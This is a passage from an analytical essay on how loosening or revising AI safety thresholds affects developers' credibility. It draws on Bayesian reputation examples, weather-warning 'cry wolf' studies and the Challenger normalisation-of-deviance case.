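In their model the public knows this chance, but people outside an AI company have to estimate it from what the company does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer is sincere, meaning that it loosens rules only when it believes they are wrong. Under deadline pressure, sincere developers loosen a rule 20% of the time and opportunistic ones 80% of the time. The developer then loosens a rule just before a release. The chance that a developer is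 sincere and loosens the rule is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance that it is opportunistic and does so is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The observer's belief that the developer is sincere should therefore fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%.

Now suppose the developer had written down in advance what would justify a change, and needed an outside body to approve it. If this cuts the opportunists' rate to 30% and doesn't change the sincere developers' rate, the belief that the developer is sincere falls only to 0.14 / 0.23, or about 61%.

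| What the observer sees | Sincere developers do this | Opportunistic developers do this | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosens before a deadline, no constraints | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| Loosens before a deadline, with prior criteria and outside approval | 20% | 30% | 61% |
| Loosens when no deadline is near | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Holds firm before a deadline, no constraints | 80% | 20% | 90% |
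| Holds firm before a deadline, with prior criteria and outside approval | 80% | 70% | 73% |

Timing matters because opportunists have an extra reason to loosen thresholds when they face a deadline. The table assumes that without a deadline they would loosen thresholds no more often than anyone else, so an observer who sees a developer do so would learn nothing about its character.

Outside approval helps only if the approver can tell good requests from bad ones. If a board turned down half of all requests at random, the two rates would fall to 10% and 40%, and the observer's belief would still fall to 37%. To cut the opportunistic rate from 80% to 30%, the criteria and the approver together have to stop five out of eight opportunistic attempts without stopping any sincere ones. A board that gets all its information from the chief executive probably won't meet that demanding standard. Criteria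 written in advance make the approver's job easier because the developer can't choose a justification to fit the model it wants to release.

Constraints also reduce the credit a developer gets for good behaviour. Holding firm before a deadline would raise the observer's belief that the developer has good character from 70% to 90% without constraints, but only to 73% with them, because many opportunists would then hold firm too. So a company that wants to show its good character might prefer to be unconstrained. The public should still prefer the constraints, which in this example reduce the overall chance of a loosening from 38% to 23%.

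Mihov and Sibert give another reason to be cautious about trusting a good record. In their model, some central bankers secretly want to use surprise inflation to raise output. They may vote against inflation early in their terms to build a reputation, especially when the economy is calm and they give up little by doing so. Similarly, an AI developer's record of keeping its thresholds is weak evidence of its credibility if its models were far from reaching them.

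In the central banking model, tough bankers never vote for inflation, so a single vote for it destroys a banker's reputation for toughness. In the example above, loosening a rule does less damage to a developer's reputation because sincere developers sometimes do it too. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. People who thought a sincere company would never withdraw a promise to pause had reason to stop trusting Anthropic, while people who thought a sincere company might do so could consider how Anthropic withdrew it.

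### False alarms and trust in warnings

Refusing to loosen a threshold can also damage credibility. A threshold that is too low will keep triggering expensive safeguards for models that don't need them, and people may start to ignore it. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect and have studied it in several settings, including alarms for car drivers and ships' crews. Some of the most useful evidence comes from weather warnings.

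LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt them before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. For some students, a computer recommended salting once the chance of a freeze reached 10%, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Some students also saw the probability of a freeze. The figures below come from LeClerc's more detailed dissertation on the experiment, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The costs and missed freezes follow from its data on how often the computer recommended salting.

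| Computer recommends salt at | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost of always following the advice | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, mostly between the 10% and 20% thresholds. Students trusted the advice at the 40% threshold about as much as the advice at 20%, even though the 40% advice missed 11 of the 18 freezes and was the most expensive to follow. An AI developer could likewise gain some trust by raising a threshold that people found annoying, without making anyone safer.

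Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on students' trust, how far they followed the advice or the quality of their decisions. But showing them the probability raised trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation and improved decisions by about three-quarters of one, across all four thresholds. A developer that worries about false alarms could therefore keep a cautious threshold and say how likely it thinks the danger is. Anthropic and OpenAI partly did this when they said they could not rule out that a model was dangerous.

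The field evidence is less consistent. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The effects are large, but the researchers could not assign false alarms at random, so areas with many of them may differ in ways the data did not capture.

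About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), for which Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves. It's hard to see how false alarms could cause so many deaths if people barely notice how common they are. But deaths are the outcome that matters, and what people tell a survey may be a poor guide to what they do when a tornado is coming.

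American forecasters have since tried issuing fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had adopted a higher threshold without becoming more skilful, so they missed more storms. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his study with Sutter had concluded that the weather service could not save lives by trading false alarms for missed storms, or the reverse, because the benefits and harms were about equal. Raising a warning threshold may restore some trust in the remaining warnings, but people also die in storms that forecasters miss.

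The closest evidence on revision comes from experiments on changing forecasts. *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) cites one experiment in which people trusted a forecaster less when successive forecasts differed, and another in which this effect was much smaller than the effect of being wrong. In the paper's own experiment, 349 students used two snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. They gave accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 3.51 out of 6 and inaccurate ones 2.40. Disagreement between the forecasters had no significant overall effect.

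These results suggest that a developer should correct a mistaken threshold instead of defending it for consistency. They apply less well to promises. People can blame a bad forecast on bad luck or lack of skill because the forecaster doesn't control the weather, but a developer controls whether it keeps a promise to pause, so people who see it break one will wonder about its motives. Students in the salting experiment also learned each time whether the road had frozen, whereas after an AI developer adds safeguards, usually nobody finds out whether there would have been a catastrophe without them.

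Lost trust may be difficult to recover. In an earlier experiment, LeClerc gave some students a series of poor forecasts and then a series of better ones, but their trust did not recover. American officials had a similar problem with the colour-coded terrorism alerts that Shapiro and Cohen criticised in *Color Bind*. The officials needed trust, but the alerts had done little to build it.

### Small relaxations that add up

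In the economists' models, a policymaker knows it is breaking a promise. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the *Challenger* disaster, described an organisation that drifted from its own standards without anyone deciding to abandon them.

Rubber rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers designed the joints assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found that it had. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. When rings from later flights showed worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted and extended the limit again. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

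Vaughan called this gradual relaxation of standards the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved followed NASA's procedures and believed their decisions were sound. Each relaxation was small, but it became the baseline for judging the next one. If an organisation allows 20% more risk at each of five revisions, it ends up accepting about two and a half times the original risk without ever having to defend an increase of more than 20%.

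The safe return of all 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last one also seemed to confirm that the engineers were right. But a run that long would happen about 38% of the time even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated each uneventful release as evidence that their latest threshold was cautious enough.

Sincerity is not much protection against this. In the example above, a sincere developer has a 20% chance of loosening a rule at each deadline. Over five independent deadlines, it has a 67% chance of loosening a rule at least once, and it may believe its reasons every time.

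Anthropic's threshold for automated research has moved far enough, in small enough steps, to be worth comparing with normalised deviance. It began in 2023 as a test of tasks that took an expert a few hours, and since July 2026 Anthropic has meant it to mark the start of runaway improvement. This isn't a clear case of normalised deviance, because the company openly explained the changes in between and the original threshold probably was too cautious. But it justified each change mainly by comparison with the previous version. Its redlines and Zhu's study of silent revisions also compare each version with the one before, so a reader who wants to know how far the threshold has moved since 2023 has to compare the first version with the latest.

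### Measured trust in AI developers

No published survey, staff poll or index from 2025–26 appears to isolate how much trust an AI developer lost by revising its framework. Ratings such as those by Stelling and colleagues score what a framework contains, so a developer could earn a higher score for a new version while fewer people believed the developer would follow it. The published reactions to Anthropic's rewrite come from people who follow the company closely, and even they disagree.

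A poll taken before and after a revision would not show how the revision affected a company's credibility, because companies often revise their frameworks around the time they release a model. Anyone who thought worse of Anthropic at the end of May 2025 might have been reacting to the narrower insider rule, to Claude Opus 4, or to something else in the news.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could describe the same invented company to everyone and vary at random whether it kept a safety rule, loosened it just before a release, or loosened it with outside approval under criteria it had published a year earlier. If trust ratings varied about as much as they did in the salting experiment, roughly 230 people per version would be enough to reliably detect a quarter-point difference on a six-point scale. Members of the public are easy to recruit, but the trust of regulators,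 employees and rival developers probably matters most.

Rivals' behaviour would be better evidence than their answers to a questionnaire. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks after Anthropic weakened its own. Zhu's counts don't show an obvious pattern. Google DeepMind's revision two months later strengthened more commitments than it weakened, while xAI's in June did the opposite. There are too few revisions, and too many other pressures on these companies, to tell whether Anthropic's example influenced either company.
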